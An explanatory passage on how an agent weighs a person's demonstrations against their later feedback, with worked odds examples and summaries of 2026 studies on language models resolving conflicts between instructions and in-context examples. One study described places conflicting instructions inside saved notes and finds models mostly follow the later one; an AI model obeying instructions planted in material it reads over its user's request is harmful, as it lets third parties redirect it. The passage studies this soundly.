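In the sphere task, the agent should follow the score over the demonstration because the score measures the goal directly. A person's demonstration and feedback are both only evidence about what they want, so which one the agent should favor depends on how reliable each is from that person. Suppose a demonstration makes goal A nine times as likely as goal B, and a later remark makes B four times as likely as A. If the two goals were equally likely at first, A is still ahead by 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If the person gave the demonstration with an awkward joystick, it might favor A by only 2 to 1, and B would then be ahead with a probability of 67%.

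Language models face a similar problem when a user's instruction conflicts with examples in the conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, and inserted earlier replies under the model's name that did something else. Across 13 models, 16 instructions and conversations of up to 50 turns, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% for one model to 99% for another, so neither the instruction nor the examples consistently prevailed. These rates were largely unrelated to the models' scores on standard tests of ability.

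Because the examples appeared to be the model's own replies, this conflict also involves models' tendency to repeat what they have already written. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, avoided this by using a single example that was not a reply. They told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse," then asked it to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray …" Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59%.

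They then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the question. A sentence that fit the new meaning, such as "The letter eats crumbs," changed almost nothing. But an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely completion again. Without the instruction, such sentences had little effect. The model seems to have used the inserted sentence as evidence about whether the instruction still applied.

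Examples can also conflict with each other. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a single example that follows a corrupted rule can make a model substantially worse at inferring the correct rule, even when the other examples are correct.

The order of the signals also matters. Goworek and Dubossarsky always put the example after the instruction, which may have given the example an advantage. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed pairs of conflicting instructions inside realistic text, such as a user's request and a page of saved notes. In 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. Order cannot fully explain the result of the word experiment, because the sentence that fit the new meaning came just as late and did not weaken the instruction.

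Favoring the later signal is often sensible, because people usually give a correction after they see what went wrong. But it can let a careless remark cancel a deliberate instruction. If a principal tells a robot that "the big cup" means the blue one, and later calls the red one "the big cup" out of habit, the robot has to decide whether the principal changed their mind or misspoke.
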